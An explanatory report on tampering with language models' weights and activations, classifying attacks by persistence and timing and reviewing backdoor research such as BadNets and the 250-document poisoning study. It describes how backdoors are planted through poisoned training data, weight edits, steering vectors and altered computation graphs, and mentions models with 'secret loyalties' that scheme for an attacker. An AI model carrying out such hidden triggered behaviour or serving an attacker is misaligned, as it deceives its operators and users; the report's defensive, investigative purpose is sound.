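# Attacks on AI model weights and activations, in training and at runtime

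## Weights, activations and the points where a model can be altered

An attack on a model's weights or activations changes what an AI system does by altering the numbers it computes with. Weights are the numbers the model learned in training. They are stored in files and are the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from its weights and each input, such as a user's question. An attacker can alter either kind, and the change can be persistent (still there after the operator reloads the model from the stored files) or runtime (gone after a restart from unaltered files). This makes four classes of attack.

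### One layer

A single layer of a neural network is enough to show the difference:

$$y = Wh + b$$

Here h is the list of numbers coming in, y is the list going out, W is a grid of weights, and b is a further list of weights known as biases. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad h=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\quad\Rightarrow\quad y=\begin{pmatrix}5\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

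Suppose somebody edits the file and changes the −1 in W to 4. The same input now gives (10, 2). But the input (3, 0) gives (6, 1) both before and after the edit, because the edited weight multiplies a zero. A tester who tried only inputs ending in zero would find nothing wrong. Real models have billions of weights and rarely such tidy zeros, but an altered weight is still present for every input and may matter only for some.

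Someone with access to the running program could add v = (5, 0) to y after the layer has finished and get the same (10, 2) without changing W. The next layer receives the same numbers either way. Adding v for every input is equivalent to changing the layer's bias from b to b + v, since (Wh + b) + v = Wh + (b + v). An investigator therefore cannot always distinguish an edited weight from an edited activation by looking at outputs alone, and has to check the files and the running program separately.

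Useful networks stack such layers with something non-linear in between. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, give the standard pair:

$$y = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The computation graph is the full list of operations that turns an input and the weights into an output (multiply by W₁, add b₁, zero the negatives, and so on). The operator usually receives it as code or as a configuration file alongside the weights. An attacker can also target the graph itself, because one extra operation can alter activations without changing any weight.

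### The residual stream and the KV cache

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector for each, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, for instance, has 96. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result back:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + f\big(h^{(l)}\big)$$

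The running vector h is called the residual stream, and each token has its own. The equation is a simplification. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) splits f into an attention part and a feed-forward part, but still calls its version schematic because it leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step. The full model still adds each layer's output to h. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all layers so far, where whatever one layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it. The same is true of a vector that an intruder adds. Each remaining layer also computes its own contribution from the altered sum, so one addition halfway through the layers can affect the final answer by many routes.

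The attention part of f moves information between tokens. For each token, three weight matrices produce three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, turns the resulting scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. Keys and values for earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token.

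*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the size of the key-value cache per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × dimensions per head × bytes per number. For a model of the Llama 3.1 70B type, that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 320 KiB, so a single request of 128,000 tokens takes about 40 GiB. Because the cache takes so much memory, operators try hard to reuse it. Requests that open with the same text can share blocks of the cache, and some systems move it off the graphics processor (GPU) into ordinary memory, onto disk or across the network. This matters for security because the cached activations outlast the step that produced them, sometimes by a long time, and an altered entry in a shared block would feed into every request that reuses the block.

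### From data to serving

Who can alter a model, and what they can alter, changes at almost every stage of its life. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, that different organisations often collect the data for a generative model, train it, deploy it and build applications on it.

Developers first collect text, mostly from the internet. Pre-training then repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token in this text. Anyone who can publish a web page could therefore contribute training data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, usually no single entity controls all the data behind a large model. A dataset may be only a list of links, and somebody who buys a lapsed domain on the list can change what the link delivers. Such an attacker alters the weights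 indirectly, by supplying text that the developer then trains on. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this method "spray and pray" because an outsider cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect.

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as example answers or human judgements about which of two answers is better. Most of this data is private, so Banerjee and Aarne expect attacks on it to need an insider. They also suspect that companies vet it less strictly than scraped text, because the known threats come from the internet rather than from staff. Outsiders can still influence fine-tuning through user feedback if a company trains on it, for example by using thumbs-up ratings. An employee with enough access can alter the training data, the training code and the weights themselves, which is more than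 any outsider can do at this stage.

Full fine-tuning may change every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original grid W alone and learns a correction that is the product of two thin grids:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers. If the correction to W is the product of a matrix B with eight columns and a matrix A with eight rows, it needs only 65,536, less than half a per cent as many. The result is an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the operator loads on top of a base model. Removing the adapter restores the base model, whereas *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) observes that full fine-tuning is hard to reverse. Adapters also make inspection harder, because the base weights can be exactly as released while the adapter changes the model's behaviour.

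During and after training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Checkpoints are ordinary files, so anyone who can write to the storage can edit or replace them.

Many models are then converted, most often by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. In a simple version, the converter picks a step size, say 0.1, and stores each weight as the nearest whole number of steps, so 0.37 is stored as 4 and read back as 0.4. Seventy billion weights take 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits (plus a little for the step sizes), which can determine whether the model fits on one machine. Anyone can convert an openly released model. Because even an honest conversion changes nearly every number in the file, simply comparing the converted file with the original won't reveal whether something else was changed too. Testing the original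 isn't enough either, because a model can look benign at full precision and behave differently once quantized. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) treats conversion as a stage with its own threats partly for this reason.

Next, someone uploads the files to a hosting site and someone else downloads them. The site can replace any file it hosts, and anyone who takes over the uploader's account can replace the uploader's files. The download often includes more than weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists adapters, tokenizers (the tables and rules that cut text into tokens) and scripts that run at load time among the things an attacker might alter. The scripts deserve the most suspicion because code running inside the process that loads the model can generally change anything that process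 holds, including the weights, activations and computation graph. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a company downloads a model and its author's code, fine-tunes the model on its own data and serves it to customers. The company controls its data and training scripts, but it has to run the author's code to load the model. Fine-tuning doesn't give the company a clean start either, because the downloaded base model may already contain a backdoor (hidden behaviour that someone planted and that appears only under a chosen condition).

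Loading copies the weights from disk into the memory of one or more GPUs and sets up the computation graph. Serving covers everything after that, as the model receives prompts, computes activations and outputs text. The server administrator can write to every part of this system, including the files on disk, the weights in memory, the program that runs the layers and the KV cache, while a customer who only sends prompts cannot directly write to any of them.

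Another tenant, meaning a different customer whose programs run on the same hardware, should not be able to write to any of it either. A tenant could do so by provoking a memory fault that flips a bit in someone else's data, or through a shared cache. Li and colleagues classified more than thirty systems and frameworks for managing KV caches and found that designs with remote or reusable caches depend on cached state without specifying how they isolate it. An operator's exposure to other tenants therefore depends on details of the serving software that the documentation may not cover.

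### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Information security traditionally groups threats by whether they compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. Banerjee and Aarne apply these categories to AI. Confidentiality means that the weights, the training data and the users' conversations stay secret. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the training data or the infrastructure for training and running the model. Availability means that the service is up when people need it.

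Attacks on weights and activations are attacks on integrity, but the line between integrity and availability is not always clear. If someone poisons a model so badly that it becomes useless for everyone, Vassilev and colleagues classify this as an availability attack, because users lose a working service. Banerjee and Aarne call it sabotage and classify it as an integrity attack, because someone altered the model. The second classification is more useful for determining whether a model is still the one its developer made.

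This report does not cover two related problems, the theft of weights and attacks made only through prompts. Theft breaches confidentiality but leaves the model working exactly as before, though a thief can study the copy and plan an alteration. A prompt changes the activations, as every input does, but only as the unaltered weights and computation graph determine. Under an integrity attack, by contrast, the model responds to a prompt differently from the model as released.

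### The two numbers in an attack paper

Papers that demonstrate an attack generally report a pair of figures. The first is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts in which the intended behaviour appears}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

For a backdoor, an attempt is an input that contains the trigger, which is the word, pattern or circumstance that switches the behaviour on. The second figure is performance on ordinary inputs, which researchers measure before and after the attack with standard accuracy tests or benchmarks.

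A stealthy attack needs a high success rate and must leave the model's ordinary performance unchanged. A backdoor that works one time in fifty is rarely worth planting, and a drop in ordinary performance can expose the attack because developers already monitor it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that broad damage to a model usually shows up in standard metrics. Banerjee and Aarne similarly note that crude edits to weights, such as adding random noise, cause a sudden jump in the error that developers log at each checkpoint.

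A targeted change to a model may barely affect its benchmark score. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, and 898 after somebody plants a backdoor with a 95 per cent success rate. Such a score typically varies by nine or ten questions between random sets of questions, so nobody will notice a drop of two. If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary prompts, the benchmark has about a 1 per cent chance of containing it. An unchanged benchmark score is therefore very weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the model.

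Both figures need context. If the unaltered model already shows the behaviour in 30 per cent of attempts, a success rate of 35 per cent means the attack had little effect. How often the behaviour appears without the trigger also matters, because people will notice a backdoor that activates at random. Papers also define success differently. One may require an exact string, while another relies on the judgement of a second language model, so a success rate of 90 per cent in one paper may well be a weaker result than 60 per cent in another. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in this field are routinely incomparable because studies lack shared assumptions and methods.

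## How to classify an attack

The class of an attack determines the repair. Restarting a server removes a vector that an intruder added to the running model, but it leaves a backdoor in the model's files where it was. Five questions, taken in this order, classify an attack:

1. What holds the change: the weights, the activations or neither?
2. Does the change survive a restart from the operator's stored files?
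3. When did the attacker make it?
4. Is its effect constant, or does a trigger switch it on?
5. What access did the attacker need?

The answers to the first two questions place the attack in one of the four classes. The answers to the other three help investigators find the attacker and decide how to test the model.

### What holds the change

Changing a weight also changes activations, so an attack's class depends on where the change begins. It is a weight attack if the behaviour comes from the learned numbers, whether somebody edited them or trained the behaviour in. It is an activation attack if the weights are intact and something else in the program changes the numbers computed from them.

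Developers who adapt a model for legitimate purposes have a similar choice. Ostermann and colleagues distinguish fine-tuning, which modifies the weights, from prompting, which modifies the input, and steering, which modifies the activations. Steering adds a vector at particular layers while the model generates text, for instance to change its tone. An attacker can use the same methods. An attack made only through the prompt counts as "neither", because a prompt changes neither the weights nor the computation.

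Wrong answers can have many causes besides an altered model. OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats*, guidance from a non-profit organisation for software security, describes a company whose customer-support agents share a database of product knowledge. An adversary sends in a support request that contains an invented return policy. Nobody has altered the model, but one agent saves a summary of the request to the database, and others then quote the policy to customers until somebody finds the entry and removes it.

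An attack called a "backdoor" does not always change a model's weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme, lists in-context learning, along with pre-training and fine-tuning, among the places where a backdoor can enter a language model. In-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, changes no weights.

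### The restart test

A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the string. A file is verified if its checksum matches a record that the developer published and the attacker could not alter. If the operator's stored files match that record, one restart is enough. The restart removes any runtime change, so an effect that remains comes either from the original release or from something outside the model. If the stored files do not match, the operator needs two restarts, first from the stored files as they are and then from verified copies. An effect that survives the first restart but not the second comes from the altered files and is therefore persistent.

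"Verified" does not mean safe. If somebody poisoned the training data, the developer may well release a backdoored checkpoint with a perfectly valid checksum.

The test is easy to get wrong when the behaviour is rare. If the behaviour appeared in one of every 50 attempts before the restart, and the restart changed nothing, 50 further attempts would still all be clean about 36 per cent of the time. It takes about 150 attempts to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The attempts also have to use the same inputs as before, because a backdoor whose trigger is absent looks the same as one that has been removed. A restart wipes the memory that might have shown what happened, so an investigator should copy that memory first.

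The operator also has to clear any KV cache that the server keeps on disk and shut the intruder out, because someone who still controls the server can add the same vector again. Security people would call that persistence, but they use the word for the intruder's access, which can continue even if each change vanishes on a restart. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that is still updated, defines persistence as keeping access to a system "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions".

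*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "persistent" in a third sense, for a backdoor that survives further fine-tuning, model merging, adapter replacement or attempted repair. A backdoor that survives every restart may not be persistent in this sense, because fine-tuning can remove it.

### The grid

The first two answers give a grid with four cells:

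| | Persistent | Runtime |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Someone edits the weights in a saved checkpoint | A memory fault flips a bit in a weight that the server has loaded |
| **Activations** | The stored computation graph contains an extra operation that changes the numbers passing through it | An intruder adds a steering vector while the model generates text |

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing backdoor attacks on language models, includes examples for two of these cells. BadEdit plants a backdoor by modifying weights directly, and TA² steers the activations with a vector. For runtime changes to weights, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites bit flips that interfere with when a language model stops writing.

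The persistent change to activations is the least intuitive of the four, because activations normally disappear once the model has answered. The change persists because the model file stores the operation that alters them, so it recurs each time the model is loaded. MITRE describes an attacker who inserts a separate network into the computation graph that changes the model's behaviour depending on the input. The inserted network has its own weights, but the original weights can all still match the release, so anyone who verifies only those will miss the attack.

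### Timing, triggers and access

How long an attacker's change lasts is a separate matter from when it is made or when it takes effect. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) sorts attacks by phase (pre-training, fine-tuning or inference, when the finished model is run) and separates the injection of a backdoor from its later activation. A bit flip in a loaded weight disappears when the operator reloads the model. If the same fault occurs during training, its effects persist in the next checkpoint and every copy of that checkpoint.

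Activations during training need particular care. For the layer y = Wh + b, one ordinary training step changes the weights like this:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta\, g\, h^{\top}$$

Here η is the step size and g gives, for each number in y, how fast the model's error grows as that number grows. The activations h appear in the update, so somebody who adds a vector v to them during training also changes what the layer learns:

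$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta\, g\, (h+v)^{\top}$$

With h = (1, 1), η = 0.1 and g = (1, 0), the ordinary step lowers both weights in the top row of W by 0.1. If we keep g the same for simplicity, the step with v = (0, 1) added lowers the second weight by 0.2 instead. v itself is not saved, so only the 0.1 difference in that weight remains when training ends. An intervention on activations during training therefore lasts only through its effect on the weights, and it belongs with the persistent changes to weights.

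How to test for an attack depends on whether its effect is constant or triggered. Li, Liu and colleagues distinguish triggered backdoors from what they call safety alignment drift, in which the model refuses too little or too much across a broad range of inputs without a trigger. They also warn against assuming that a trigger is a single string. Researchers have used long text templates, topics, cues in another language and even vectors that correspond to no text, so a tester who searches only for odd words will miss many possible triggers.

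The same attack can change a model's behaviour both with and without its trigger. Li, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on poisoned data and counted how often each gave a harmful answer that its safety training should have prevented. The unaltered Llama-2-13B-Chat did so in about 11 per cent of attempts. After five different poisoning attacks, the rate stayed at 9 to 12 per cent without the trigger but rose to between 84 and 96 per cent with it. On the smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same five attacks also raised the rate without the trigger, from 21 per cent to between 27 and 38 per cent.

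That second result is somewhat uncertain because the baselines for both models are multiples of one nineteenth, so they may rest on very few prompts. Fine-tuning itself may also account for part of the rise, since Li, Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. A constant drift can therefore be an accident, but an accident is much less plausible when a model misbehaves only in response to a particular phrase.

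The access an attack needed narrows the list of suspects. For attacks on fine-tuning, Li, Liu and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

- adding examples to the training data
- reading and writing the weights
- publishing an adapter for others to download
- uploading data to a company's fine-tuning service

A serving system has other kinds of access, such as write access to the running process, a shared cache or the machine's memory. Someone with more access than an attack required could also have carried it out, so the required access is only the minimum the attacker had and doesn't identify the attacker.

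Li, Huang and colleagues list the access that each type of attack needs and rate the practicality of poisoning data as "high", editing weights as "medium" and steering activations as "low". The ranking makes sense for the scenario they describe, in which an attacker builds a backdoored model and uploads it to a public site. The order could easily be the reverse for a rogue administrator at the company that serves the model, who already has the weights and can steer the model without retraining it.

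### Why outputs cannot settle the class

Take a layer that has no bias to begin with:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad h=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\quad\Rightarrow\quad Wh=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

An intruder who adds v = (0, 1) to h changes the output to (5, 2). Somebody who leaves h alone and gives the layer a permanent bias of (2, 1) gets (5, 2) as well, because

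$$W(h+v) = Wh + Wv$$

and Wv is (2, 1) whatever h is. The two changes agree on every input, so no amount of prompting can tell them apart.

The same shift can belong to any cell of the grid. The bias of (2, 1) may be in the checkpoint or only in the server's memory. The step that adds v may be part of the stored graph, or an intruder may add it to the running program.

This equivalence holds only for a constant v. If the intruder adds v only when the prompt mentions a certain company, or only for some tokens, no fixed bias can reproduce the result. Edited weights can sometimes reproduce an addition that varies with the input. If the intruder adds Mh, where M is a fixed matrix, then W(h + Mh) = (W + WM)h, so replacing W with W + WM gives identical outputs.

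The equivalence also fails if the model normalises between the addition and the layer. Suppose the model first divides each vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average of its squared entries). Adding v to (1, 1) now shifts the layer's output by about (0.16, 0.26), while adding v to (2, 0) shifts it by about (1.12, 0.63), and no single bias produces both shifts. Transformers usually normalise the input to each layer, so a bias in the next layer cannot simply replace a vector added to the residual stream. A bias in the previous layer can, because the model adds that layer's output directly to the stream. Raising that layer's output bias by v has exactly the same effect as adding v to the stream at that point for every token.

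The layer also needs a bias term, which many recent language models lack. In those models, an attacker would have to add one to both the weight file and the graph, which leaves an extra entry for an investigator to find.

### Cases that straddle the grid

An adapter contains weights, so a malicious adapter that the operator's configuration loads at every start is a persistent change to weights. If an intruder instead tells a server that loads adapters on request to load one from elsewhere, the change lasts only until the next restart, so it counts as a runtime attack even though the adapter is a file.

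A KV cache on disk is the opposite case, because it holds activations that can outlast the program. An altered entry is best treated as a runtime change, since the operator can remove it by deleting the cache, without replacing any part of the model. The restart test leads to this classification only if the operator also deletes the cache.

Attacks that modify a prompt template don't fit in the grid. A prompt template is the fixed text and formatting that the serving program wraps around a user's message, and some file formats package it with the weights. MITRE added an entry for these attacks in July 2026. An attacker can use the template to insert hidden instructions into every request, and the instructions survive a restart. The attack is therefore persistent, but it changes neither the weights nor the way the model computes activations from them. A checksum of the whole file would reveal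 the change, but comparing only the weights would not.

The same effect can belong in different cells depending on how the attacker produced it. Gu and colleagues study attacks that make a model slow or expensive to run, for example by making it write far more than needed. The attacker can use a crafted prompt, poisoned training data or a bit flip. The prompt falls outside the grid, the poisoned data changes the weights persistently, and the bit flip changes them at runtime. Gu and colleagues therefore record the delivery channel separately from the part of the computation that uses more resources. They also point out that such an attack often leaves the model's answer unchanged, so someone who checks only the answers may miss the attack.

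### Other classifications

Five published schemes sort the same attacks by other properties, and each suits a different job:

| Scheme | Sorts attacks by | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Type of system, stage, goal, capability and knowledge | Stating a threat model before an attack |
| MITRE | The attacker's purpose and technique | Recording and comparing incidents |
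| OWASP | Use of the system, its development or the live installation | Deciding which team needs which protection |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | The method that installs the backdoor | Comparing attacks in experiments |
| Banerjee and Aarne | What the attacker wants from the model | Judging severity |

The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 has no obvious place for runtime changes. Vassilev and colleagues class control over a model's parameters as an attack on training, and say it is most common in supply-chain attacks and in federated learning, where many participants send in updates to a shared model. For deployed models, they discuss altered inputs and attacks on availability and privacy. They leave attacks on the hosting platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, where a flipped bit or an injected vector would probably belong. Of the six capabilities they list for attackers of predictive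 systems (those that classify or forecast), control of the source code is closest to what steering requires. Their scheme covers the attacker's knowledge much better than the grid, which ignores it. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little more than its answers, and a range of gray-box cases lies in between.

OWASP uses "runtime" to describe where an attack happens. It calls editing the weight file on a production server "direct runtime model poisoning" and recommends protections that include access control and checksums for the stored parameters. In the grid, this edit is persistent. A reader of an incident report therefore can't tell from the label "runtime poisoning" whether a restart will help. The definition also covers tampering with the model's input or output logic, but it doesn't mention the activations in between. For earlier stages,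 the contents list of the 2025 edition of the guidance separates poisoned data, poisoning in the development environment and poisoning through the supply chain, so a company can tell whether to look at its data, its own staff and machines, or its suppliers. OWASP thus answers the third and fifth questions better than the first two.

MITRE comes closer to the grid. Its entry on manipulating a model has separate headings for poisoned weights, modified architecture, malware in model files and modified prompt templates. The modified architecture heading covers stored changes to activations. Steering a running model fits the entry badly, because the entry concerns the model artifact (the stored package) and its bundled components. An older wording, in MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model*, says that manipulating a model gives the attacker "a persistent change in the system". One incident can also need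 two labels, since training on poisoned data appears both under poisoned weights and in its own entry. Unlike the grid, MITRE also rates how far each technique has got in practice. Malware in model files is rated "Realized", while poisoned weights and modified architectures are rated only "Demonstrated".

Only Li, Huang and colleagues give activation attacks their own category. Their four families are data poisoning, weight poisoning, hidden-state attacks (hidden states are activations) and chain-of-thought attacks, which use crafted prompts to corrupt the model's written reasoning. The families are based on method, so they don't match the grid's categories. Data poisoning and weight poisoning both alter the weights, but weight poisoning also includes inserting specialised layers, which changes the graph. A chain-of-thought attack through the prompt alters neither weights nor activations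 in the grid's sense. The hidden-state family is also loosely defined. They define it by behaviour that appears only when the model reaches certain internal states, but their example, TA², adds a vector from outside, which an attacker can switch on without any trigger in the prompt.

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar problem. It describes backdoors as a special type of data poisoning but includes BadEdit, which edits the weights directly.

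Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They describe three kinds of subversion: systematic political bias, basic backdoors, and secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty schemes on the attacker's behalf in many situations and needs no trigger. They consider political bias the least worrying because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking political questions. They consider secret loyalties the most severe in the long run, though they believe current models lack the abilities required.

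This is a good way to decide how much an attack matters, but it doesn't show where the change is. Banerjee and Aarne note that the same poisoning technique could produce a basic backdoor in one model and a secret loyalty in a more capable one. None of the routes they describe goes through activations, even though an intruder who steered a deployed model would violate its integrity by their definition. They also rank direct edits to weights as a lesser threat because zeroed weights and random noise are easy to detect, but that reason applies only to crude edits. Li, Liu and colleagues offer better support for the ranking. In their tests, weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on current open ones.

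A secret loyalty is also hard to classify under the fourth question. It has no trigger, but its effect isn't constant, because the model would act on it only when the situation suited the attacker. Finding no trigger phrase and no general bias would therefore not rule it out.

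## Backdoors planted during training

An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data can plant a backdoor without opening a weight file, because the developer's training process changes the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts this with malware in a model file, which is code that runs when somebody loads the file. A backdoored model has instead learned to behave differently under some condition, and it need not contain any malicious code.

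### How poisoned examples become a rule

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the ones in the training examples. Suppose the training set contains clean examples (x, y) and poisoned examples (x̃, ỹ), where x̃ contains the trigger and ỹ is the output the attacker wants. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in D_{\text{poison}}}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(\tilde x),\tilde y\big)\right]$$

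θ is all the weights, F_θ(x) is the model's output for x, and L is the loss on one example. The first sum is small if the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, and the second is small if the model gives the output the attacker chose whenever the trigger is present. The training program processes every example the same way, and only the attacker knows which ones belong to the second sum.

A tiny classifier for road signs shows how one set of weights can satisfy both. It computes a score:

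$$s = wx + ut$$

The input x is 1 for a stop sign and −1 for a speed-limit sign, and t is 1 if the sign has a sticker and 0 otherwise. A positive score means "stop" and a negative one means "speed limit". Suppose training on clean signs has reached w = 2 and u = 0, so that the model correctly scores every clean stop sign 2 and every clean speed-limit sign −2. A common loss function is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the size of the score, counted as negative if the answer is wrong. Each clean sign then has a loss of 0.13. The attacker adds stop signs with stickers, labelled "speed limit". These also score 2, which is wrong according to their label, so each has a loss of 2.13.

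The next training step lowers both w and u, since both multiply a 1 in the poisoned example. Lowering w makes the scores of clean signs worse, so training on the clean examples raises w again. It can't raise u, because t is 0 in all of them. Over many steps, w recovers while u keeps falling. Once u reaches −4, a stop sign with a sticker scores 2 − 4 = −2, which is the attacker's answer, and its loss has fallen to 0.13. The loss on clean signs is also 0.13, the same as before the attack.

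In real networks, no input is reserved for the trigger, so training has to build a trigger detector from weights that are also used for other tasks, and training on clean examples can disturb that detector. If the trigger also occurs in clean data, those examples directly train the network against the attacker's rule.

### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced this attack on neural networks. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model and accepts it only if its accuracy on a private test set reaches a target a*. If θ* is an honestly trained model, the attacker's model θ′ has to meet two conditions:

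$$\text{accuracy}(F_{\theta'}) \ge a^* \quad\text{and}\quad F_{\theta'}(x)\neq F_{\theta^*}(x)\ \text{ whenever } P(x)=1$$

P is a function that returns 1 if the input has the trigger and 0 otherwise. The trigger can be any property of the input, however subtle.

Their first test used a small network that read handwritten digits with 99.5 per cent accuracy. The trigger was a bright mark in a corner that was dark in every clean image, so no clean image paired the mark with a correct label. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's answer for at most 0.09 per cent of the images with the mark.

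A second network found and classified American road signs. It classified more than 90 per cent of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried the trigger, a sticker the size of a Post-it note. It also misread a photograph of a real stop sign on which the researchers had stuck a yellow note. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent for the three stickers tested, against 90.0 per cent for a network trained without the backdoor. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 per cent to between 76.3 and 84.7, so a customer who checked each type of sign separately might well have noticed.

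The researchers partly located the detectors. In the digit network, some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger. The road-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in a later layer became active only when a sticker was present.

Those neurons help explain why the backdoor partly survived retraining. The researchers retrained the network's final layers on clean Swedish signs and left the earlier layers unchanged. The retrained network was 74.9 per cent accurate on clean signs, compared with 72.7 per cent for one retrained from a model without the backdoor. With a sticker on the sign, the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent, while the other network's was 70.2 per cent. The abstract gives a larger drop, of 25 per cent, but the results show a drop of that size only after the researchers also amplified the trigger-detecting neurons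 by editing weights directly.

### How many documents it takes

A language model learns to predict the next token of its training text, so a poisoned document only has to contain the trigger followed by the text the attacker wants. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an implausible amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

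The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (essentially, weights) from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

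Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably degraded. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100.

A poisoned document had about 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data is easy to work out:

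| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| One poisoned token in every | 29,000 | 620,000 |

Success doesn't depend on the share of poisoned documents. If it did, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 of them for the larger model. A possible reason, suggested by the sign classifier, is that adding clean examples makes the poisoned ones rarer but doesn't directly undo what the model learned from them. Souly and colleagues add that larger models also need fewer examples to learn something.

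Tests with only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents can't distinguish a threshold of 110 from one of 240, so they are limited evidence that the threshold is "near-constant" across model sizes. Timing is better evidence, because models of different sizes acquired the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. This pattern was clearest in the runs with 500.

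In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger, starting from a checkpoint halfway through its original training. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the success rate again depended mostly on how many there were. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the trigger worked.

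### What the gibberish leaves unproven

Gibberish is convenient for research because researchers can measure the effect in a model that can't yet follow instructions. It is also very simple to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 analysis of compromised agents, therefore cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex policy for stealing data. Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, likewise limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour.

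The Llama experiment did use a harmful behaviour, but planted the backdoor through fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their study covers models up to 13 billion parameters, and there seems to be no published replication on larger ones. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless take it to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models "of any size".

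The 250 documents also have to reach the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comments that an attacker leaves on web pages and estimated that about 0.13 per cent of attempts would end up in the final training data. At that rate, 250 documents require about 190,000 attempts. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. An outsider could therefore still carry out the attack, but it would take a large commenting campaign.

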